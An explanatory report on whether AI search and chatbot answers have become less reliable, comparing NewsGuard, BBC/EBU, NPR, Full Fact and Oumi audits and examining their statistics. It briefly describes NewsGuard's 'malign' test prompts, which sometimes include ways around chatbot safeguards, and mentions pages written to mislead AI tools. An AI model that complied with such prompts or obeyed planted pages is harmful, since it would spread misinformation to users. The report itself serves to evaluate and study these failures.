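# Whether AI search and answer tools have become less reliable, and how people judge doubtful answers

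## How does an AI tool answer a search question, and what would count as getting worse?

An AI answer tool replies to a question with text written by a language model and drawn wholly or partly from web pages. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. The best-known AI answer tools are AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can look up pages before they reply. Google said in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that more than a billion people were using AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a later company figure of more than two billion.

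A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages and leaves the reader to choose among them. An AI answer tool also chooses and summarizes the pages, so it can make errors that a list of links cannot. People who complain that these tools are getting worse may be referring to false answers, refusals, or links to pages that contain nothing about the subject. A tool can improve in one of these ways while it gets worse in another.

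### From the question to the answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, shows the record of one complete search. Asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the model writes the search query "claude shannon birth date", and the search returns a Wikipedia page. The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a link to the page with a short quotation from it.

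Even in this simple case, the model may answer without searching. Anthropic lists recent events, prices and facts that may have changed as reasons for Claude to search, and "established facts" among the things it answers directly. Shannon's 1916 birth date looks like an established fact, so the model could just as well have answered from memory, with little risk. But if a welfare threshold changed last spring, the training text may hold only the old figure. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, a test of search tools on questions about government services, use "search bypass" to mean a wrong answer that a model gives without searching, when it could have answered correctly if given the right page.

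If the model does search, it first turns the question into queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher typed neither the year nor the name CHS-114. Google uses the term "query fan-out" for sending several related queries at once. For example, a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds might lead to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free methods and ways to keep weeds from coming back.

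A rewritten query can fail to match what the person asked. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) counts it as a query failure when the search leaves out an essential name or condition, or drifts to something irrelevant. The query can also include details the person never typed. According to OpenAI, if ChatGPT's memory feature has stored that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan restaurants in that city. Two people can therefore ask the same tool the same question and trigger different searches.

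The next step is retrieval, in which the tool finds web pages and passes their text to the language model. The search may miss the right page. It may also find a page on the right subject with the wrong details, as can happen when two reports of the same event differ. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) calls this error "source divergence." Or the page may be out of date. An old company profile may name a former chief executive, for example, and it looks much like a new one. On some subjects, which Google calls data voids, few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones dominate what the tool retrieves. The tool may also retrieve a page that somebody wrote to mislead it.

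When a search turns up nothing current, the model can still write an answer. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI systems on workplace tasks, describes models that answer from outdated training data instead, with no warning to the reader. Such an answer looks like one that came from the web.

Then the model writes its answer, and it may misread a page it retrieved. One AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The model may also make up a detail. "Hallucination" properly means a statement that a language model makes up and that neither the facts nor its sources support, but many people now use the word for any mistake. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI-assisted search, reports that the digital-literacy expert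 Mike Caulfield complains about this looser use. Caulfield's example is a photograph that people share as a picture of Shirley Slade. Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search, usually handled the photograph correctly but sometimes accepted it as real because it had faithfully summarized web pages that were wrong. The model had invented nothing, so a model less prone to invention would have given the same false answer from the same pages.

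The answer alone is not enough to tell these errors apart. Liu and colleagues take each question that a model got wrong and ask it again with search switched off and the correct government page supplied. If the answer is still wrong, they record a comprehension failure. If it is now right, they check the log of the first attempt. They record search bypass if the model never searched, and retrieval failure if it searched but missed the page. If the search found the page, they record a grounding failure, meaning that the model had the evidence but did not use it properly. Every error gets exactly one label, which depends partly on the order of the steps. For example, if a model never searched but also gets the question wrong when given the page, the error is recorded as a comprehension failure.

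In the last step, the tool attaches the links. In the Shannon record, the sources come before the sentences. But Maarten de Rijke, who studies information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam, says in Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search* that in many cases models write the content first and look for evidence afterwards. Google's *AI features and your website* also says that models find more supporting pages while they are generating the response. A link added this way may lead to a page on the same subject that never influenced the sentence beside it.

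*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of tools that carry out long searches, separates three faults at this step: a link that is dead, malformed or invented; a claim with no link; and a link to a page that does not support the claim. The Shannon record comes close to the third. Its quotation from Wikipedia gives the dates of Shannon's life and ends before it mentions Petoskey. Shannon was born there, but a reader who sees only the quotation can confirm the date and not the town.

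An answer is ungrounded if its cited pages do not fully support it, even if it is true. The number of ungrounded answers a study finds depends partly on what it counts as support. Xu and colleagues split each AI Overview into single claims and sort them into five classes: the cited pages support the claim directly, support it only in broader terms, conflict with one another about it, contradict it, or do not address it. They count the broader-terms class as supported, which a stricter grader would not. Results also depend on whether a study counts claims or whole answers. If one claim in an overview of ten is unsupported, only a tenth of the claims are unsupported, but the whole answer is ungrounded.

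### Three things that share a name

Headlines about "AI search" or "ChatGPT" can refer to products that work differently. An AI Overview appears on some Google searches without the user asking for it. A version of Gemini writes it, working together with Google's ranking systems. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the overviews "can and will make mistakes". Users cannot turn the feature off, but after a search they can choose a filter that shows only links. Google's AI Mode may run on different models from AI Overviews, so the same question can bring up different text and links in each.

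A person chooses to open a chatbot with web search, and the chatbot may or may not search before it replies. A language model that answers from memory retrieves nothing, so it has no pages to cite and no information about events after its training text ends. ChatGPT worked this way when it launched in November 2022, and Claude did until it gained web search in March 2025. Comparing ChatGPT in 2023 with ChatGPT today may therefore mean comparing a model without search to one with it. Similarly, if a new model invents facts in a test with search switched off, that shows little about its answers when it writes from retrieved pages.

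Even a test with search switched on may not match what the public sees. Kale sends questions through the companies' programming interfaces and allows two searches for each. Liu and colleagues run every model's searches through one outside service, Exa, so that differences between search engines do not affect the comparison between models. Both choices make sense for their purpose, but neither reproduces what someone gets from the ChatGPT app. An audit, in which outsiders put a fixed set of questions to a public tool and grade the replies, comes closer, but the auditors usually cannot see how the tool produces its answers. When Willison first tried AI Mode, for example, it displayed a message that it was running five searches but did not show what they were.

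### Counting false answers

A tool can fail to help by giving a false answer or by giving none. A refusal, or a reply that the tool does not know, is a non-response. The false-answer rate is the share of all questions, including those left unanswered, that get a false reply:

false-answer rate = share of questions answered × error rate among those answered

Suppose that someone puts the same 100 questions to an earlier and a later version of a tool. The numbers are invented.

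| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 60 | 100 |
| Right | 48 | 85 |
| Wrong | 12 | 15 |
| No response | 40 | 0 |
| Error rate among those answered | 20% | 15% |
| False-answer rate | 12% | 15% |

The later version gives far more right answers, and each answer it gives is more likely to be true, but it also makes more false statements. One newspaper could correctly report that accuracy had risen from 48% to 85%, and another could correctly report that false answers had gone up by a quarter.

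The later version may even have improved on every kind of question. If it gets only 5 of the original 60 wrong, down from 12, and 10 of the 40 that the earlier version declined, it still gives 15 false answers, three more than before. Because it now answers every question, it would need to cut its error rate among answered questions from 20% to 12% just to keep the number of false answers at 12. That is difficult if the declined questions were the hard ones, and training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance pushes a model towards answering them anyway.

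Which version is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. If each right answer counts as a gain of 1, each non-response as 0 and each false answer as a loss of *c*, the earlier version scores 48 − 12*c* and the later one 85 − 15*c*. The later version scores higher as long as *c* is below about 12, which is surely the case for a pub quiz but may not be for the dose of a medicine.

Graders also have to decide what counts as a wrong answer and what counts as no response. In the test by Liu and colleagues, each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model that picks two of three correct options scores the same as one that picks none. For AI Overviews, the closest thing to a refusal is a results page with no overview, which still gives the reader links. Leaving these searches out of the total produces a higher false-answer rate than including them.

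### Trust and reliance

The harm from 15 false answers depends on who believes them and acts on them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who study how people check AI-generated answers, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a belief or attitude about a system, and reliance is what a person does with its output. One can occur without the other, as when someone in a hurry uses an answer from a tool they think poorly of, or someone who thinks well of a tool still looks up a drug dose elsewhere.

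Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the tool is right on the kind of question asked. Too much trust leads to what Irons and colleagues call misuse, which is accepting wrong answers, and too little leads to disuse, which is rejecting answers that would have helped. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much to trust the tool on a particular kind of question. Suppose that 80 of the 100 invented questions concern settled facts and 20 concern the day's news, and that the later version gets 4 of the first group wrong and 11 of the second. It is then right on 85% of all the questions, but on 95% of those about settled facts and 45% of those about news. A person who expects it to be right 85% of the time on both kinds trusts it slightly too little on settled facts and far too much on news.

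### Three senses of "less reliable"

In the simplest sense, a tool becomes less reliable when its answers are more often false. The false-answer rate is the share of all questions that get a false answer. The error rate among answered questions is the share of the tool's answers that are false, so it applies to a person who already has an answer on the screen. The two rates can move in opposite directions, as the invented example shows.

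A tool can also become harder to check. Its answers may be as accurate as before, but more of them lack links or link to pages that do not contain the claim. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and see whether it supports the answer. That advice becomes less useful as answers without supporting sources become more common, because a reader who cannot find the claim on the page still does not know whether it is false.

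Finally, a tool can become less consistent, giving different answers when the same question is repeated or slightly reworded. Google acknowledges that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may bring different responses in AI Mode, and its help page for AI Overviews suggests trying several versions of a question. Some variation is proper, as when a forecast changes with the weather. But when the facts haven't changed, inconsistency makes a correct answer on Monday weaker evidence that Tuesday's will be correct. It also makes decline harder to establish, because ordinary variation can look like a trend in an audit that tests each question only once in each of two years.

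## Have answers about the news become less accurate?

Repeated tests show that chatbots have become much less cautious, but not that their answers about the news have become steadily less accurate. The best-known evidence of a decline is *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogs false stories. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. BBC journalists graded AI answers twice within that year and found significant problems in 51% of them the first time and 37% the second, an improvement that conflicts less with NewsGuard's result than it seems to.

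### How NewsGuard tests chatbots

Each round of the test starts with about ten false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three ways of putting each claim to a chatbot. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally. A "leading" prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more details. A "malign" prompt is meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, and sometimes includes instructions for getting around its safeguards. With ten claims, each tool gives 30 replies.

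Analysts then classify each reply as a debunk if it refutes the claim, a false answer if it repeats the claim (even with a warning to be careful), or a non-response.

Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's report on the June 2025 round, describe how six of 11 chatbots repeated as fact a false claim about the war between Israel and Iran. During the war, people posted a flight-tracking screenshot as proof that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. The flights in the screenshot belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, and both the airline and the tracking site said that no Cargolux plane had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked the chatbots whether the flight data showed Chinese planes carrying military aid to Iran. Britain's *Telegraph* and an Australian news site had already run the story, so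 the chatbots could have taken the claim from news reports.

### What the doubling consists of

False answers nearly doubled between the two Augusts, but the chatbots also debunked false claims more often. The earlier figures come from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). The last row of the table can be calculated from the other rows.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
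|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| No response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Error rate among those answered | 26% | 35% |

In 2024 the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and got 18 of those answers wrong, an error rate of 26%. If they had answered every prompt in 2025 with the same error rate, 26% of replies would have been false, up from 18%. By this calculation, answering more prompts accounts for 8 points of the 17-point increase, and the higher error rate accounts for the other 9. Counting the rise in the error rate first changes the split to 11 points from the extra answers and 6 from the higher error rate. The disappearance of refusals therefore explains between about half and two-thirds of the increase.

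The drop in refusals may explain the whole rise in false answers, because the prompts that chatbots used to decline were probably not a random selection. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers in 2024 had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics, and to hold back when they did not know the answer. If the chatbots became no worse at the kind of prompt they were already answering, those prompts would still produce 18 false answers for every 100 prompts overall. The other 17 would have to come from the 31 prompts that the chatbots used to decline, an error rate of 55%. That is high but believable for fresh hoaxes that a chatbot has little information about. Because the claims differed between the two years, we cannot tell from the totals whether the tools became worse at the old questions or just started to answer harder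 ones.

NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader "fail rate," which counts both non-responses and false answers as failures. It fell from 49% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. But if each false answer again counts as a loss of *c*, against a gain of 1 for each debunk, the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18*c* and the 2025 ones 65 − 35*c*. The 2025 chatbots score higher only if *c* is below about 0.8. If being misled by a hoax does at least as much harm as a correct debunk does good, the 2024 chatbots were better.

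The malign prompts complicate this judgment. When someone asks for help writing propaganda, a refusal is arguably the right reply, yet it counts as a failure here. And if the chatbot produces the propaganda, it has not misled the person who asked. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the malign and leading prompts on the grounds that some people use chatbots in these ways. That is a good reason to test for misuse, but because a third of the prompts are malign, the 35% does not measure how likely a person asking in good faith is to get a false answer.

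Chatbots also gave false answers to good-faith questions. When asked in August 2025 whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep," six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim, a Russian fabrication, as fact, The Decoder reports.

### The choice of month

Between July 2024 and July 2025, however, the rate of false claims fell. NewsGuard (2024) found them in 30% of replies in its first round, in July 2024. *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025) reported 20% a year later. NewsGuard published the July 2025 figure on August 20, 2025, and announced the near-doubling 15 days later.

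The table below adds the figures from NewsGuard's reports for September to December 2024 and for March and April 2025, and Talbot and Olson's figures for June. It leaves out the January 2025 round, which covered seven languages, and the May 2025 round, for which NewsGuard reported results on claims from a single Russian propaganda network. The last column can again be calculated from the others.

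| Round | False | No response | Debunked | Error rate among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
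| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Comparing August 2024 with August 2025 makes the increase in false answers look larger than it does in yearly averages, because August 2024 ties for the lowest rate in the table and August 2025 has the second highest. The false-answer rate averaged 26% across the six rounds of 2024 and 29% across the five rounds of 2025. Average debunks rose from 50% to 63%, and non-responses fell from 24% to 8%. Among prompts that the chatbots answered, the average error rate fell slightly, from 34% to 31%.

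The false-answer rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the year between the two Augusts. OpenAI released a new ChatGPT model that August, but one tool out of ten cannot move the average that far. The claims had also changed, and they are much harder in some months than in others. NewsGuard suggested that July's figure might have been low because there was little fast-moving news, in which false stories spread faster than fact-checks. It gave a similar explanation for September 2024, when fact-checkers had widely debunked several of the hoaxes, which concerned prominent subjects.

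The set of tools also changed, though this matters less. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had joined the panel by March 2025. When NewsGuard gave it the December 2024 prompts, it repeated false claims 30% of the time and gave no answer 53% of the time. NewsGuard left it out of the August 2025 comparison, returning to the original ten companies. Even if DeepSeek had given no false answers in July 2025, the other ten tools would have averaged 22% that month, so its absence can explain at most 2 points of the jump to 35%.

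The monitor later became quarterly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a false-answer rate of "more than 28%" across 11 tools, including DeepSeek. The other ten tools could have averaged at most about 32%. That is lower than in August 2025, but the difference is well within the usual variation between rounds. NewsGuard tested the same 11 tools again in May 2026, but the public summary, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), does not include a percentage.

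### What 30 replies can show

NewsGuard named individual chatbots for the first time in August 2025. The Decoder lists scores from 10% false answers for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 47% for Perplexity, an AI search service, and 57% for Pi, a chatbot from the company Inflection. Each score comes from only 30 replies. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

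where *p* is the share of false answers and *n* the number of replies. With *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 30, the margin is 17 percentage points either way. A tool that scored 35% could thus have a long-run rate of anywhere from 18% to 52% on prompts of this kind.

Many of the differences between tools are therefore small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT's 40% and Copilot's 37% are 12 and 11 false replies out of 30. Axios reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% in a year, which is an increase from two false replies to five. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between Claude, which gave 3 false answers, and Pi, which gave 17. The same is true of Perplexity's rise from no false answers in August 2024 to 14 a year later, which has not been explained.

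Even a 17-point margin is probably too narrow. The formula treats the replies as independent, but a chatbot that repeats a hoax when asked about it neutrally will probably also repeat it when the prompt assumes it is true. If all three replies about a claim always had the same result, the 30 replies would give no more information than 10, and the margin would be 30 points.

The average across all the tools has a similar weakness, because every tool faces the same ten claims. If every tool gets one of them wrong on every prompt, that claim alone adds 10 points to the average. With 300 replies in each round, the formula gives a margin of about 7 points for the change between two rounds, which makes an increase of 17 look more decisive than it is. The table gives a better idea of how much the rounds vary. Of its 55 possible pairs of rounds, five differ by 17 points or more, including the two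 Augusts. A gap of that size is unusual but not rare, and it is weak evidence of a trend when the rounds in between do not show one.

### The BBC's two rounds

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current news for *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), and its journalists graded the answers. They counted factual errors, poor sources, missing context and opinions presented as fact as possible "significant issues", so an answer could have a significant issue without containing a factual error.

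The BBC repeated the exercise in May and June 2025 as part of a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%.

The first change, a drop of 14 points, has a margin of error of about 8 points by the same kind of calculation, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The drop in accuracy problems is only 6 points, with a margin of about 7, so it may be due to chance. The true margins are again somewhat wider because all four tools answered the same questions. The BBC data are therefore fairly good evidence that the answers improved in some respect, but not that they became more accurate.

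The BBC also used paid versions of some tools in the first round and free versions in the second. If paid versions tend to give better answers, the switch would have hidden some of the improvement.

The BBC's period differs from the one in NewsGuard's headline. Between the nearest rounds in NewsGuard's table, December 2024 and June 2025, the false-answer rate fell from 40% to 28%, so both organizations recorded an improvement over roughly the same half-year. But December 2024 was NewsGuard's worst round, so this fall is no better evidence of a trend than the rise between the two Augusts.

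The EBU study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is better known for finding at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, as judged by journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Only the BBC had done an earlier round, so the 45% describes only the middle of 2025. Comparing it with the BBC's earlier 51% would mix a change over time with differences between countries, languages and graders.

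### Chatbots, search summaries and ordinary links

Someone who used an AI tool with an error rate of a quarter or a third might have done no better with an ordinary search. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare the two for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story, then put the 30 questions, in English, to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. Three of the search engines also produced AI summaries often enough to grade.

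One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and outlets friendly to the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot the researchers asked rejected the premise, and so did Google's AI Overview.

NPR graded each reply on three points: whether it opened with a correct answer or a direct challenge to the premise, whether it analyzed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR counted a reply that passed all three as a debunk, one that failed all three as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled." The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

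Meta AI gave one of the replies that NPR did not accept as a debunk. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally, it attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published such a report, but pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its reply that it could find no official confirmation.

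For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted a reply as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story in any way. A page of ordinary results failed if all of its relevant links repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the AI summaries failed more often than the ordinary results, but the chatbots failed less often, even though the test is lenient on search engines. A page with one sound link and several false ones passes, although the reader may click on a false one.

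Google's AI Overviews appeared for all but three of the questions and usually debunked the false story. Summaries from Microsoft's Bing appeared for fewer than half of the questions, and most of them did not debunk it. Bing's poor record is therefore based on fewer than 15 summaries. The search engine DuckDuckGo fell between the two.

A Google spokesperson told NPR that questions like these are rare and that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links. The first point is a fair reason not to treat the results as an error rate for ordinary searches. The second matters little in the comparison with search engines, because a reply failed there only if it did not challenge the story at all. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Bing would therefore appear to have improved if someone repeated the test with the same questions,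 even if it handled new hoaxes no better.

The chatbots in NPR's test also debunked a larger share of false claims than those in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, about 75% compared with 65%, but most of the difference may come from the choice of tools and prompts. NPR left out Pi and Perplexity, which had the worst scores that month, and it used no malign prompts. The Decoder gives August 2025 scores for five of NPR's six chatbots, all except Grok, and together those five debunked 71% of the claims. An increase from 71% to about 75%, on different and arguably easier prompts, is not good evidence of progress.

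### Errors on the day of a fact-check

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots since February 2026 at a particularly difficult time, just before it publishes its own article about a claim. Its reporters write a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask about the claim and send it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They ask again after the article appears.

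Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, three of the five models accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate, and there is no earlier period to compare the figure with. The 39 errors are entries in a list, 33 from before publication and 6 from after. Many entries cover more than one model, so 39 is not the number of wrong replies. For instance, one entry covers four models that mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one of a march in May 2026.

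Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern pictures or video, so the trial mainly tests whether a chatbot can identify an image, which is a different skill from summarizing news reports. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image files. This is a serious objection, because a chatbot that cannot open the post has to guess from whatever text it can find. But people who see a suspicious post may well paste the link, and a chatbot that cannot see the picture could respond that it can't.

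OpenAI and Google also objected to the versions Full Fact had tested. The charity used the companies' programming interfaces, which OpenAI said did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from the newest and appears in 7 of the 33 entries. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had published its articles, when the correct answers were much easier to find.

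In the second round of questions, after the fact-checks were online, every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself. Some errors remained, and Grok made a new one. It had falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, said the UK had "lost its moral compass." After the article appeared, it dropped that claim but denied that Mamdani was the mayor. Because of such corrections, an audit can find very different error rates in the same tools depending on whether it tests them on the day a hoax appears or a week later. NewsGuard gives this as the reason that attempts to repeat its audits often produce different results.

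### How the questions shape the score

None of these tests uses a random sample of what people ask about the news. NewsGuard, NPR and Full Fact all start from claims already identified as false or doubtful. The tools do much better on questions about ordinary news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories that the BBC had published the same day, in February 2026. One question asked which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The four best models were right more than 90% of the time. GPT-5 scored 85%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69%. The best systems in earlier tests of this kind had scored about 70% to 80%, which points to progress, although the questions were different.

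The researchers then changed one detail in some of the questions to give each a false premise, as when a person misremembers who said something. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on well-formed questions but between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. Changing one detail in a question can therefore affect scores far more than a year of new models has changed NewsGuard's averages.

A model can score low here even when it recognizes the false premise. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false premises but chose the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 pointed out only 59% but got 70% of the answers right, often because its search had found the correct facts anyway. NewsGuard looks for an explicit refutation, so it would probably have ranked Gemini higher.

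The multiple-choice format raises the scores too. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average. The models' scores also varied by language, averaging 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and about 90% on those from the other five. In NewsGuard's multilingual round, chatbots repeated or did not refute more than half of the false claims in Russian and Chinese.

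Web search also appears to reduce accuracy in tests on hoaxes but improve it in tests on ordinary news. NewsGuard attributes much of the rise in false answers to search, because chatbots now use unreliable pages to answer questions they used to decline. But in the test with BBC-based questions, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% when researchers switched search off. Both findings can be true, because most pages about a hoax may be false in its first hours, while most pages about an ordinary news story are accurate.

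How much a higher error rate on hoaxes affects the average user depends on how often people ask about hoaxes. If 1 in 20 questions about the news concerned a hoax that was still spreading, a rise in the false-answer rate on those questions from 18% to 35% would raise the rate across all news questions by less than one percentage point. Most people would not notice that change, but people who asked a chatbot whether a rumor was true would get about twice as many false answers.

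## Have answers to settled factual questions improved, and do their sources support them?

Google's AI Overviews became more accurate on settled factual questions between October 2025 and February 2026, rising from 85% to 91% correct on a test of obscure questions. In the same test, the cited pages appeared to support the answers less often than before, but that comparison covers only 158 questions. Larger audits found that unsupported statements are common, but each measured support only once, so they cannot confirm the decline.

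### Oumi's test of obscure facts

The New York Times asked the AI start-up Oumi to run the test and published the results in April 2026. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the set. Human "AI trainers" wrote questions with a single answer that does not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions where the two answers agreed.

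The trainers also tried each question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong. SimpleQA is therefore harder than a random set of factual questions, at least for a model that answers from memory. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, got 38% right without searching. The questions are much easier for a tool that can search, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of them.

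The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that 85% of answers were correct in October, when Google's Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search.

One of the remaining errors was the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. The overview linked to a travel blog with inexact information, a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987, and a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella that did not mention the opening date. A reader who opened all three could have learned that the year was in doubt, but not which year was right.

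Other errors were easier to catch. One question was when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview answered that there was no record of it, but linked to the Hall of Fame's own website, which lists Ma as a member.

### The drop in supported answers

The Times reported that the cited sources did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February. If so, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44). Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), instead gives 37% and 56% as shares of all answers, including wrong ones, for the 158 questions that had usable overviews and citations in both rounds.

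| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Ungrounded share of correct answers | 42% | 60% |

The share of correct and fully supported answers fell by 14 points. The margin of error for a change between two samples of 158 is about 11 points, and probably a little less here because the questions were the same, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The February figure is also close to the 39% in Oumi's larger sample of 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews, but no similar figure from a larger sample supports the October one. The 5-point rise in accuracy among the 158 questions is within the margin of error, so the case for an improvement in accuracy depends on the larger samples.

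Oumi's method of checking support excluded most of its questions. Many links in AI Overviews lead to a particular passage on a page. Oumi kept an overview only if all its links were of this kind and it could find the passages. It then compared the overview with only those passages, so a claim counted as unsupported if the evidence was only elsewhere on the page. If Google changed how it chooses passages when it switched to Gemini 3, the share of supported answers could have fallen even though the cited pages were just as good. The share could also have fallen because the newer overviews were longer, since each additional claim could be unsupported.

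### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because the benchmark contained errors and did not reflect what people search for. Google later added that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

The benchmark contains errors. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, for example, and some had more than one right answer. If that estimate is correct, up to 3 of the 9 percentage points of error that Oumi found in February may come from these faults.

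Google researchers found more problems with SimpleQA when they built a cleaner version, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, the researchers had 1,218 questions left, and they dropped 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The true share of bad questions in SimpleQA is probably lower than 12%, because at several earlier steps the researchers had favored questions that leading models got wrong, and such questions are more likely to have wrong reference answers.

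Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the original and cleaned versions are within about 3 points of each other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Haas and colleagues deliberately made the cleaned version harder. Removing and correcting bad questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. They then removed questions that all the leading models could answer, and the score fell to 55.6. Still, the same faulty questions were in the benchmark in both October and February, so they can make both accuracy figures too low but can hardly explain a six-point rise.

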